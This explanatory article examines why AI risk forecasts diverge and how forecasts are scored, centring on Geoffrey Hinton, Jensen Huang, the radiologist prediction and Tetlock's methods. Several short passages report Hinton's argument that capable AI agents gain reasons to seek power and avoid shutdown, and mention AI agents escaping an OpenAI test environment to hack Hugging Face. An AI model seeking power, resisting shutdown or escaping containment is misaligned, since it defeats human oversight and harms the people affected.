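# Why experts disagree about AI's long-run effects, and whether forecasts of transformative technology can be trusted

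## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do years or decades from now, and how they will change economies, governments and humanity's prospects. Published estimates from researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters differ widely.

People in the field use the term p(doom) for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a reporter it was 99.5%, in a profile that ran as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, considers it effectively zero, according to Field's *Why do Experts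 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Less famous researchers are also divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

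Economic forecasts have a similar range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) places Daron Acemoglu at the sceptical end: he expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of growth of 30% a year or more, one of five scenarios that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares. Yudkowsky's forecast in the same comparison is extreme about survival but not about growth, which he expects to stay at 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds.

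### Four questions

People often conflate four questions: what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, how widely people will use them, and how that use will affect society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is deployed in common products; and it has measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users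 within two months. Because the speed at which a capability spreads can vary so much, it needs a separate forecast.

Even experts who try to answer only one of the questions may end up answering another. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when they could do the same for every *occupation*. In both cases they told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The two events are nearly the same, yet the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The researchers could not explain the gap, but one of their guesses is that the word "occupation" made respondents think about adoption anyway. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those who named a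 probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

A cleaner method is to have forecasters assume an answer to one question before they answer the next. Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and collected economic forecasts for each. In the "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. When asked to assume this case, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when they were given no case to assume.

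The event also needs a definition. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The threshold and the date can also change the estimate a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a standing expert panel's estimates of the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. For a much smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, the median is 62% by 2050.

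### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A forecast names an event, a date and a probability, so that people can check it later. A scenario describes a course of events and may carry no probability at all. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be grave, without waiting for agreement on the odds. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way. A warning is meant to change what people do. If it succeeds, the event does not happen, and the warning looks like a missed forecast even though it was useful.

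Different listeners can take the same statement as a forecast, an expression of uncertainty or a warning. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. That resembles a forecast, since it gives an event, a date and a lower bound on the probability. Inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes, but the public hears a safety alarm, much as if Boeing's head of safety had announced one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

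That misunderstanding involves two kinds of confidence, confidence that an event will happen and confidence in the probability assigned to it. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair gives heads a 50% probability, and will still give it 50% after three heads in a row. Someone who knows nothing about a coin, which may be bent either way, also starts at 50%, but will raise that probability a good deal after three heads. Both start out equally confident of heads, but the first is much more confident in the 50%. Readers can't tell from a bare "10%" how confident the forecaster is in that number. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on a model that would yield them.

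### Resolution criteria

To check a forecast, people need rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. These rules are called resolution criteria. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* collects old forecasts with and without them. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone with the measurements can mark right or wrong. Another forecast, from 1964, was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but nobody can decide whether a chess computer qualifies. Words such as "likely" also make forecasts hard to score, because they don't specify a probability. A forecaster who turns out right half the time did well if she was 50% confident and badly if she was 90% confident, and "likely" could mean either.

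The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors use a clairvoyance test for forecasting questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it means. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues admit that some of their questions may have failed the test, since people could still argue over what makes a country a "formally declared nuclear power".

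The difficulty is greater for AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel's own members agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050.

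Strict criteria can produce answers that look pedantic. The same panel's median estimate was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone who had predicted only a "government clampdown on AI" would have claimed to be right.

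### The Brier score

Once an event has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A forecaster who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

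Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it worsens to 0.30. Any number other than her real belief gives a worse expected score, and statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Such a rule removes the temptation to shade a forecast towards the less embarrassing mistake, which matters in a field where many forecasters are also trying to warn people.

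The Brier score penalizes an extremely overconfident forecast little more than a very overconfident one. If AI does not end humanity, a 99% forecast that it would scores 0.980 and a 99.99% forecast scores 0.9998, although the second gave survival only a hundredth of the probability that the first did. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them clearly, at 4.6 and 9.2. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to an event that then occurs.

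### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about a tenth of the events they rate at 10% should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Tetlock and colleagues write the score as the sum of a calibration term and a "refinement" term, which falls as discrimination improves.

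Imagine 100 countries, of which 10 will suffer a coup. The base rate, the frequency of such events in the past, is also 10%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10% to all 100 countries | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Good sorter | 40% to 20 countries (8 coups), 2.5% to the other 80 (2 coups) | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 |
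| Timid sorter | 60% to the 10 countries with coups, 40% to the other 90 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which countries are in danger. The good sorter is equally well calibrated and much more useful. The timid sorter separates the cases without error but scores worse than the first forecaster, who only looked up the base rate, because the timid sorter's probabilities are so far from the real frequencies.

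The table also shows why a score means little without a baseline. Because the event is rare, answering 0% for every country would score 0.10. A score of 0.09 therefore shows little skill, even though it is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts of which states would become declared nuclear powers. Among the candidates they chose, 5 of 42 questions resolved as "yes" over 25 years, a base rate of 12%. They deliberately left out countries like Iceland and Fiji, and the rate would have been far lower if they had included every country. Extinction by AI has no past cases, so a forecaster who wants a base rate must use one from other events, perhaps earlier technologies or the extinction of other species. That choice can largely determine the forecast.

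### How risk adds up over time

Forecasts with different end dates are hard to compare by eye, because a small yearly risk accumulates. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability *P* that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If an event has a 1% risk of happening each year, the chance that it does not happen in a hundred years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%. The risk over the century is therefore 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common but mistaken shortcuts. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, and others average them and get 1%.

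Inverting the formula converts forecasts over different periods into annual risks, which can be compared. A 10% risk within ten years is about 1.05% a year, while a 10% risk by 2100, counted from 2026, is about 0.14% a year. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore be forecasting annual risks that differ by a factor of about seven.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant, which few people who worry about AI believe. If the panel's medians for a catastrophe under rapid progress are treated as one person's view, they imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half that afterwards. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also matters. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero, her average is 1% a year. But her risk over the century is 43%, not the 63% that the formula gives for a constant 1%, because she sees a 50% chance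 that there is no risk at all.

### What an outcome can show

A single outcome cannot prove a 10% forecast wrong. If the event happens, the forecaster gets a poor score of 0.81, but she had given it a one-in-ten chance. If it doesn't happen, the result fits her forecast almost as well as it fits a rival's forecast of 1%, favouring the rival by a factor of only 1.1. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. Suppose she gave 10% to each of 29 unrelated events and none of them occurred. If her probabilities were right, there was less than a 5% chance of that happening, so others could fairly conclude that she sets them too high.

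Extinction offers no such series, and if humanity dies out, nobody will remain to record that *x* was 1. Every recorded score will therefore come from a world in which *x* is 0 and the Brier score is *f*². The lowest forecast always scores best in that world, whatever the real danger was, so the rule no longer rewards honesty. Many of these forecasts also run to 2100, when most of the forecasters will be dead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the task for related reasons: feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

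Forecasters can build a record on lesser events, such as an AI disaster that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, because people will still be alive in 2050 to check the forecasts. But no score can show whether skill at forecasting events of that size carries over to forecasting extinction.

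## Hinton's view that nobody can predict AI with confidence

Geoffrey Hinton spent about fifty years working on neural networks, the brain-inspired systems behind today's AI, while most of his field thought they would never work. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that research, and he now says his main mission is to warn people how dangerous AI could be. He also believes that nobody, including himself, knows what will happen.

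In a December 2024 interview with the Nobel Prize organisation, published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said that anyone who says "it's all going to be fine" is crazy, and that people who think AI systems will inevitably take over are "crazy too". Because nobody knows what will happen, he wanted much more basic research soon into whether people can stay in control of things more intelligent than themselves.

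Hinton repeated the point in June 2025 on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said that people who claim to know just what will happen and how to deal with it are "talking nonsense". He described two extremes: his friend Yann LeCun, who believes people will always be in control because they will build AI to be obedient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is sure that AI will kill everyone if anybody builds it. Hinton thought the true probability was somewhere in between, but said he didn't know where. He often says 10% to 20%, but "that's just gut". He doesn't go higher because people are still the ones making these systems, and with enough research they may find a way to build AI that never wants to harm them.

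Hinton is doubtful partly because people have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves. The only good example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and there the gap is small and evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen". One example is too few to give a base rate for how often such control succeeds.

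At a July 2025 conference session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton also argued that an AI takeover is possible. To be useful, an AI agent must be able to set itself subgoals, much as a person flying from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to pursue both. If the argument is right, it shows that the danger is real, but not how likely it is.

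### The fog argument

Hinton compares predicting AI's future to driving at night. He gave the fullest version of the comparison to corporate personnel chiefs in late 2024, in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*. A driver on an unfamiliar, winding road often follows the tail lights of the car in front. As that car pulls away, its lights dim with the square of the distance, so at three times the distance they are a ninth as bright. But in fog, each yard removes the same fraction of the remaining light. If 10% of the light gets through 100 yards of fog, only a tenth of that, or 1%, gets through 200 yards. A driver who sees clearly at 100 yards in fog expects to see something at 200 but sees nothing.

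The table sets both kinds of dimming to 10% at 100 yards, so that they can be compared.

| Distance | Dimming with the square of distance | Dimming in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yards | 10% | 10% |
| 200 yards | 2.5% | 1% |
| 300 yards | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 yards | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |

Making a lamp brighter extends its range much less in fog than in clear air. In clear air, light dims with the square of distance, so a lamp ten times as bright is visible about three times as far away. In this fog, it is visible only 100 yards farther. If forecasting works the same way, each tenfold improvement in data and methods will let forecasters see only a fixed number of years further ahead, which will not be enough to predict a distant decade.

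Hinton gave timescales for the comparison in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*. He said people can see clearly for "maybe one or two years" and have no idea beyond that. He described whatever happens in ten years as "something we can't predict now".

Hinton's view assumes that forecasters lose a large, fixed share of their foresight each year. Suppose half of what they can foresee survives each year. Then 25% is left after two years and 0.1% after ten, which fits his description. But if 80% survives each year, 64% is left after two years and 11% after ten, so forecasters can still foresee a little at ten years. The loss is exponential in both cases, so the conclusion that nobody can see ten years ahead depends on the rate of loss, and Hinton gives no measurement of it. He also doesn't say whether the rate is the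 same for every question. Researchers can study how forecast error grows with time.

The argument also involves two different exponentials. Hinton introduced the fog by saying that people aren't used to exponential growth, and his interviewer, Parker Mitchell, replied with a riddle about a pond whose lilies double every day and cover it on day 30. They cover half the pond on day 29, though many people guess near day 15. Fast growth at a known rate is easy to forecast, even if it is unintuitive. Anyone who knows that the lilies double daily can work out the date exactly.

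Exponential growth is hard to predict when its rate is uncertain. Suppose one forecaster thinks some measure of AI ability doubles every year and another thinks it doubles every 18 months. After two years, the first expects a 4-fold increase and the second a 2.5-fold increase, a modest disagreement. After ten years, they expect increases of about 1,000-fold and 100-fold. This example supports the fog comparison better than the pond example does, because a small error about the present rate leads to a very large error in the long-range forecast.

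Hinton's main evidence is how badly people in his own field predicted the present. In 2010, he said, even enthusiasts for neural networks would not have believed that within 14 years they would have GPT-4, which he called a not very good expert at everything. He had made the opposite mistake in the 1980s, when he and David Rumelhart worked on backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and at first thought it would "solve everything". The results disappointed them for decades, mainly because the networks, the training data and the computers were far too small. If they had said at the time that it would work with a million times more of everything, it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse".

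So he was too optimistic in the 1980s and too pessimistic in 2010. This is good evidence that experts misjudge the timing of AI progress, but weaker evidence that nobody can foresee anything about it. Hinton says that he recognised the danger of AI becoming smarter than people only a few years ago, whereas others had recognised it 20 years earlier, and he credits Alan Turing with the idea in the early 1950s. Perhaps they saw something he could not. Or perhaps, with many people guessing about the future, some were bound to guess well, and nobody could have known at the time which ones.

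### A probability from someone who won't predict

Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of extinction leaves both outcomes open, so it is consistent with his saying that nobody knows what will happen. A person can be very unsure of an event and still assign it a probability, as with heads on a coin that nobody has examined. Hinton calls people crazy if their probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, and such probabilities require strong evidence.

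The choice of 10% to 20% over, say, 3% or 40% is harder to explain. Hinton told The Diary of a CEO that "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities". At the July 2025 session, the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% over the next 20 years. Hinton answered, "More or less, yes," and added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". When Thompson checked what the number meant, Hinton confirmed that it was a 20% chance of AI killing everyone, not a certainty of its killing a fifth of humanity.

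The period attached to the figure also changes. PureSource News reported that Hinton, in a mid-2026 talk, gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. If the risk is constant, 20% over 20 years is about 1.1% a year, roughly three times the 0.35% a year implied by 10% over 30 years. Hinton would need to explain that difference if he had a model. A gut feeling doesn't require an explanation, but other people shouldn't quote the number as if someone had measured it.

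His forecast of when AI will surpass people is more specific. In the Nobel interview he gave a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in between 4 and 19 years. A year earlier he had said between 5 and 20. Both ranges run from the end of 2028 to the end of 2043, so a year of AI news had not changed his estimate. He added that it could take much longer or possibly a little less. Giving only a 50% chance to a 15-year range is cautious, which fits his view that nobody can predict AI with confidence. The forecast would be hard to score because he didn't say how to judge whether AI had become smarter than people.

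Hinton is much surer that it will happen eventually. He said leading researchers hardly disagree that it will, unless "we blow ourselves up" first. Part of his reason is that AI systems can share what they learn in a way that people can't. Developers can run many copies of the same neural network, have each copy study a different part of the internet, and then average the changes to their connection strengths, so that every copy gains from what all of them studied. That advantage would exist in any decade, so Hinton can be confident that it will happen without being able to name a year.

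The most coherent reading of Hinton's position is that he is confident about the direction of AI progress, is unsure about its timing, and does not know what will happen once AI is smarter than people. This is more moderate than his remark to Kantrowitz, in which he ruled out predicting anything about ten years from now.

Hinton has mostly kept to his own limits on prediction when discussing jobs. In the Valence talk he said he suspected AI would get rid of many jobs, but that LeCun thought otherwise and nobody knew. He pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work in large numbers. By July 2025 he was stressing a difference from the industrial revolution. When machines replaced physical strength, people moved to jobs that needed intelligence, but once machines replace intelligence too, he asked, "what else have we got?" Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says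 tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* that he went further at the end of October 2025, saying that the technology companies cannot make their investments pay unless AI replaces human labour. This claim is conditional, so it would still be true if few people lost their jobs and the investors lost their money. None of these statements has a date or a probability, so nobody can show that they are wrong.

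### The dispute with Jensen Huang

In September 2026 the argument about AI and extinction reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had over 110 million views by Axios's count. Two weeks later the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about Hinton's estimate.

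Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) reports that Huang also said the 10% figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He thought such talk did harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for. In *'Don't ship the product'*, Dina (2026) reports that Huang called the warning irresponsible and cited Hinton's old advice about radiologists as a failed prediction.

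Hinton's most important prediction was right, contrary to the claim that all his predictions were wrong. He predicted that neural networks would learn to do complicated things if researchers kept working on them, and he held to this for decades while nearly everyone in computer science disagreed. Nvidia has benefited from his being right. His student Alex Krizhevsky made AlexNet, the team's breakthrough image-recognition network, practical by programming it to run efficiently on Nvidia's chips.

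Huang has a stronger case when he calls the 10% figure unscientific, but Hinton had already conceded this. Scribner notes that Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. The two men still disagree about whether an eminent scientist should tell the public his guess.

The failed prediction about radiologists is a reason to doubt Hinton's judgement of timing, but it doesn't show that his estimate of extinction risk is too high. He expected too much of AI in 2016 and too little in 2010, so his record is a reason to be less sure of his estimate, but not to lower it. The difficulty of predicting AI's long-run effects also applies to Huang's argument that it will create jobs and broadly benefit society.

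Hinton replied in an interview with the Guardian in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports him as saying that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

It hardly matters that the 10% in Hinton's bus comparison is a guess, because most people would also refuse to board at 1% or 30%. But the comparison fails if the chance is tiny, because people board buses every day knowing that a crash is possible. LeCun would say that the chance is tiny, and a comparison that assumes 10% doesn't show that he's wrong. Although Hinton says he isn't predicting, "at least a few per cent" is still an estimate, however vague.

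The comparison fits less well with what Hinton thinks people should do. A passenger can wait for another bus, but Hinton told The Diary of a CEO that nobody is going to stop AI development, because AI is too useful for too many things, including healthcare, education and weapons. On the day the Guardian published its interview with him, he and several hundred other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. This is closer to demanding better brakes on a bus that everyone has already boarded. People also disagree about whether a guess of this kind should guide policy at all.

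Huang's view on containment is close to Hinton's. Both spoke after AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang told Klein that testers have to isolate agents properly, and that if the laboratories say there is no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supported outside safety auditors. But he treats control of AI as an engineering problem that companies can solve, whereas Hinton thinks nobody yet knows whether it has a solution.

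### The radiologists

Hinton made his best-known failed prediction in 2016, on stage at a machine learning conference in Toronto. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (reprinted from the New York Times in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*), though he allowed that it might take ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes his best-remembered line, that a radiologist was like "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" but had not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the argument seemed compelling. Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected.

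The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in 2026. Radiologists now use AI to decide which scans need attention first, improve image quality and help summarise reports. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, 1,041 are for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). René Vidal, a professor of engineering and radiology, singles out MRI scanning, where AI can produce a good image from fewer measurements, so more patients can be scanned in the same time. A Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop a tool for kidney images saves 15 to 30 minutes on each one.

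But these tools are mostly narrow. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, explains that a typical model does one task on one type of image, such as checking chest scans for lung nodules. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know what to use each one for. Doctors still make the diagnoses and write the reports.

Meanwhile, the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% over the decade, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and hospitals still can't find enough of them. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Residency programmes, which train new doctors in the specialty, offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. In one survey, average pay that year was $571,000, up 9% in twelve months. Mousa puts it at $520,000, over 48%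 more than in 2015.

Several things kept radiologists in work. By Mousa's account, they spend only about a third of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and talking to patients. The American public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A company that retrains an approved model has to get it approved again. Private insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because a faulty system could harm many more patients at once than a bad doctor. Demand also rose, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster. Radiologists' case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

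Hinton has explained the mistake in more than one way. In the Valence talk he said he had predicted that "we wouldn't need radiologists anymore" in five years, and that he had been off by a factor of two, or possibly three. He added that he had meant the reading of scans. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been talking only about image analysis. At the July 2025 session he said he had been off by roughly a factor of three, partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical professions are.

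Hinton's "factor of three" is a new forecast rather than a measurement of his past error, because it means that what he expected in 2021 will happen in about 2031. In the Valence talk he made another, saying he was "very confident" that in perhaps ten years an AI would read almost all medical scans and a doctor would check the result. That would be 2034, 18 years after his original statement, which is more than three times the five years he first gave. This forecast is also more modest, since it still includes a doctor.

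Hinton breaks his own rule here, making a confident ten-year forecast in the same conversation in which he explained his fog analogy. He might answer that he knows more about image recognition than about the fate of humanity, and that a single task is easier to forecast. But in 2016 he made a forecast about the same task, with the same expertise and over five years instead of ten, and he was wrong. If "completely obvious" meant 99%, that five-year forecast gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. His record with scans is better evidence for his doubts about prediction than for his new forecast.

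Gans draws a different lesson by separating Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic part of radiology without human help, which was a claim about what AI can do and so within his expertise. His advice to stop training radiologists depended on much else, including how doctors spend their day, who pays them, what regulators allow and how many scans patients need, and he had no special knowledge of those. Gans thinks scientists often slide in this way from things they know to calls for action that they don't fully understand.

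He and his co-authors had studied the question for their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five jobs that would remain for people in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when a person has information the machine lacks. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do this work. Their forecast has turned out much better than Hinton's, even though they knew less about neural networks.

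If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, today's shortage would be worse. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so doctors who began one that year were finishing around the time Hinton expected AI to overtake them. The length of the training explains why he felt he had to speak early and why being wrong by a few years mattered so much.

Gans also argues that radiologists' survival should reassure other workers. People had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, and if AI did not displace people from a job so exposed to it, other jobs should be safer than many fear. Herpfer agrees, but only as long as AI can't do every task that a job involves. Radiologists are also unusually well protected, because Medicare will not pay for a scan that no physician has read. No comparable rule requires a person to write advertising copy or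 answer a customer's call.

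## The view that careful forecasters can put useful probabilities on AI's future

The forecaster de Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that every decision contains an implicit forecast. A hospital that kept training radiologists in 2016 expected to need them in the 2020s, and a government that puts off regulating AI is betting that the danger is not close. People making such decisions can state their forecasts as probabilities, so that others can score them and they can learn from the results.

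Philip Tetlock started studying forecasts in 1984, as he recalls in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. American liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line would push the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev then began reforms that neither side had expected, and within a few years the country collapsed. Both sides' predictions had been vague, which made it easy for them to explain the outcome afterwards and still feel they had been right. Conservatives said Reagan had won the cold war, and liberals said the Soviet economy had been crumbling anyway.

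Tetlock went on to collect numerical forecasts from specialists. When they said they were 85% sure of something, it happened about 65% to 70% of the time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joked that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the New York Times, and Tetlock considers this a roughly accurate summary of his data. Tetlock doesn't think experts are useless, though. An expert who gives numbers instead of only saying "very likely" can find out that what she calls 85% likely has happened 65% of the time, and correct for it.

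Groups of forecasters often give accurate probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, which combine many people's predictions. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts of AI's effects are among the most consequential, so a good average record is only limited reassurance about them.

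### How to make a forecast

To predict whether an AI company is about to change its leadership, a forecaster first turns this into a question that people can settle later, such as whether the chief executive will leave the post within the next 12 months. The resolution criteria should cover awkward cases, such as a long leave of absence or a move to chairman.

She then looks for a base rate. If 12 of every 100 chief executives at comparable companies leave in a given year, she starts at 12%. Next she adjusts for what is unusual about this case. Suppose the board has just criticised the chief executive in public, and such criticism is three times as common before a departure as otherwise. The odds of a departure rise from 12:88 to 36:88, which is a probability of 29%.

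She then keeps updating her forecast. If six months pass without any news, half as much time is left for a departure, and her probability should fall to about 16%. Tetlock says that forecasters in his tournaments sometimes lowered their probabilities too quickly as a deadline approached, and scored badly when the event happened at the last minute. The best forecasters avoided both keeping an old number for too long and overreacting to the news.

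The last step is to combine her forecast with other people's.

A forecaster asking about AI's long-run effects can't look up the 12% or the factor of three, so she has to guess both. The procedure still has some value because it makes her write the guesses down, which lets a critic say which one is wrong. If two people arrive at 2% and 20% this way, they can find out whether they disagree about the base rate or about how unusual AI is.

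### Why a median can beat most forecasters

In the example below, five people forecast a quantity that turns out to be 100. In the second row, every forecast is 50 lower, perhaps because all five relied on the same outdated trend.

| Errors | Five forecasts | Median | Error of the median | Forecasters with larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60, 80, 95, 130, 150 | 95 | 5 | 4 of 5 |
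| Mostly shared | 10, 30, 45, 80, 100 | 45 | 55 | 2 of 5 |

The median forecast lands near the truth when forecasters' errors are independent, because some people guess too high and others too low. But if they share an error, the median contains it too. The median is then no more accurate than a typical forecast in the group, and the more accurate forecasts are the ones that looked like outliers.

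The same thing happens with averages, for which the mathematics is simpler. If *b* is the error that everyone shares, *s* is the typical size of each person's own independent error, and *n* is the number of forecasters, then

expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

Suppose *s* is 20. With no shared error, going from one forecaster to a hundred cuts the expected squared error from 400 to 4. With a shared error of 30, it falls only from 1,300 to 904, and no number of extra forecasters can bring it below 900.

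Forecasters who study AI read many of the same papers and follow the same trends, so they probably share some errors. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would not have corrected these underestimates.

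### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock tested these methods on a large scale in the Good Judgment Project. From about 2011, the project competed against other research teams in a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Forecasters answered questions about the Syrian civil war, Spanish bond yields, Russia's plans in Crimea and whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Most questions were about the next one to six months, so forecasters soon learned how accurate they had been. Some worked alone and others in teams, and they received different kinds of training, which let the researchers compare methods.

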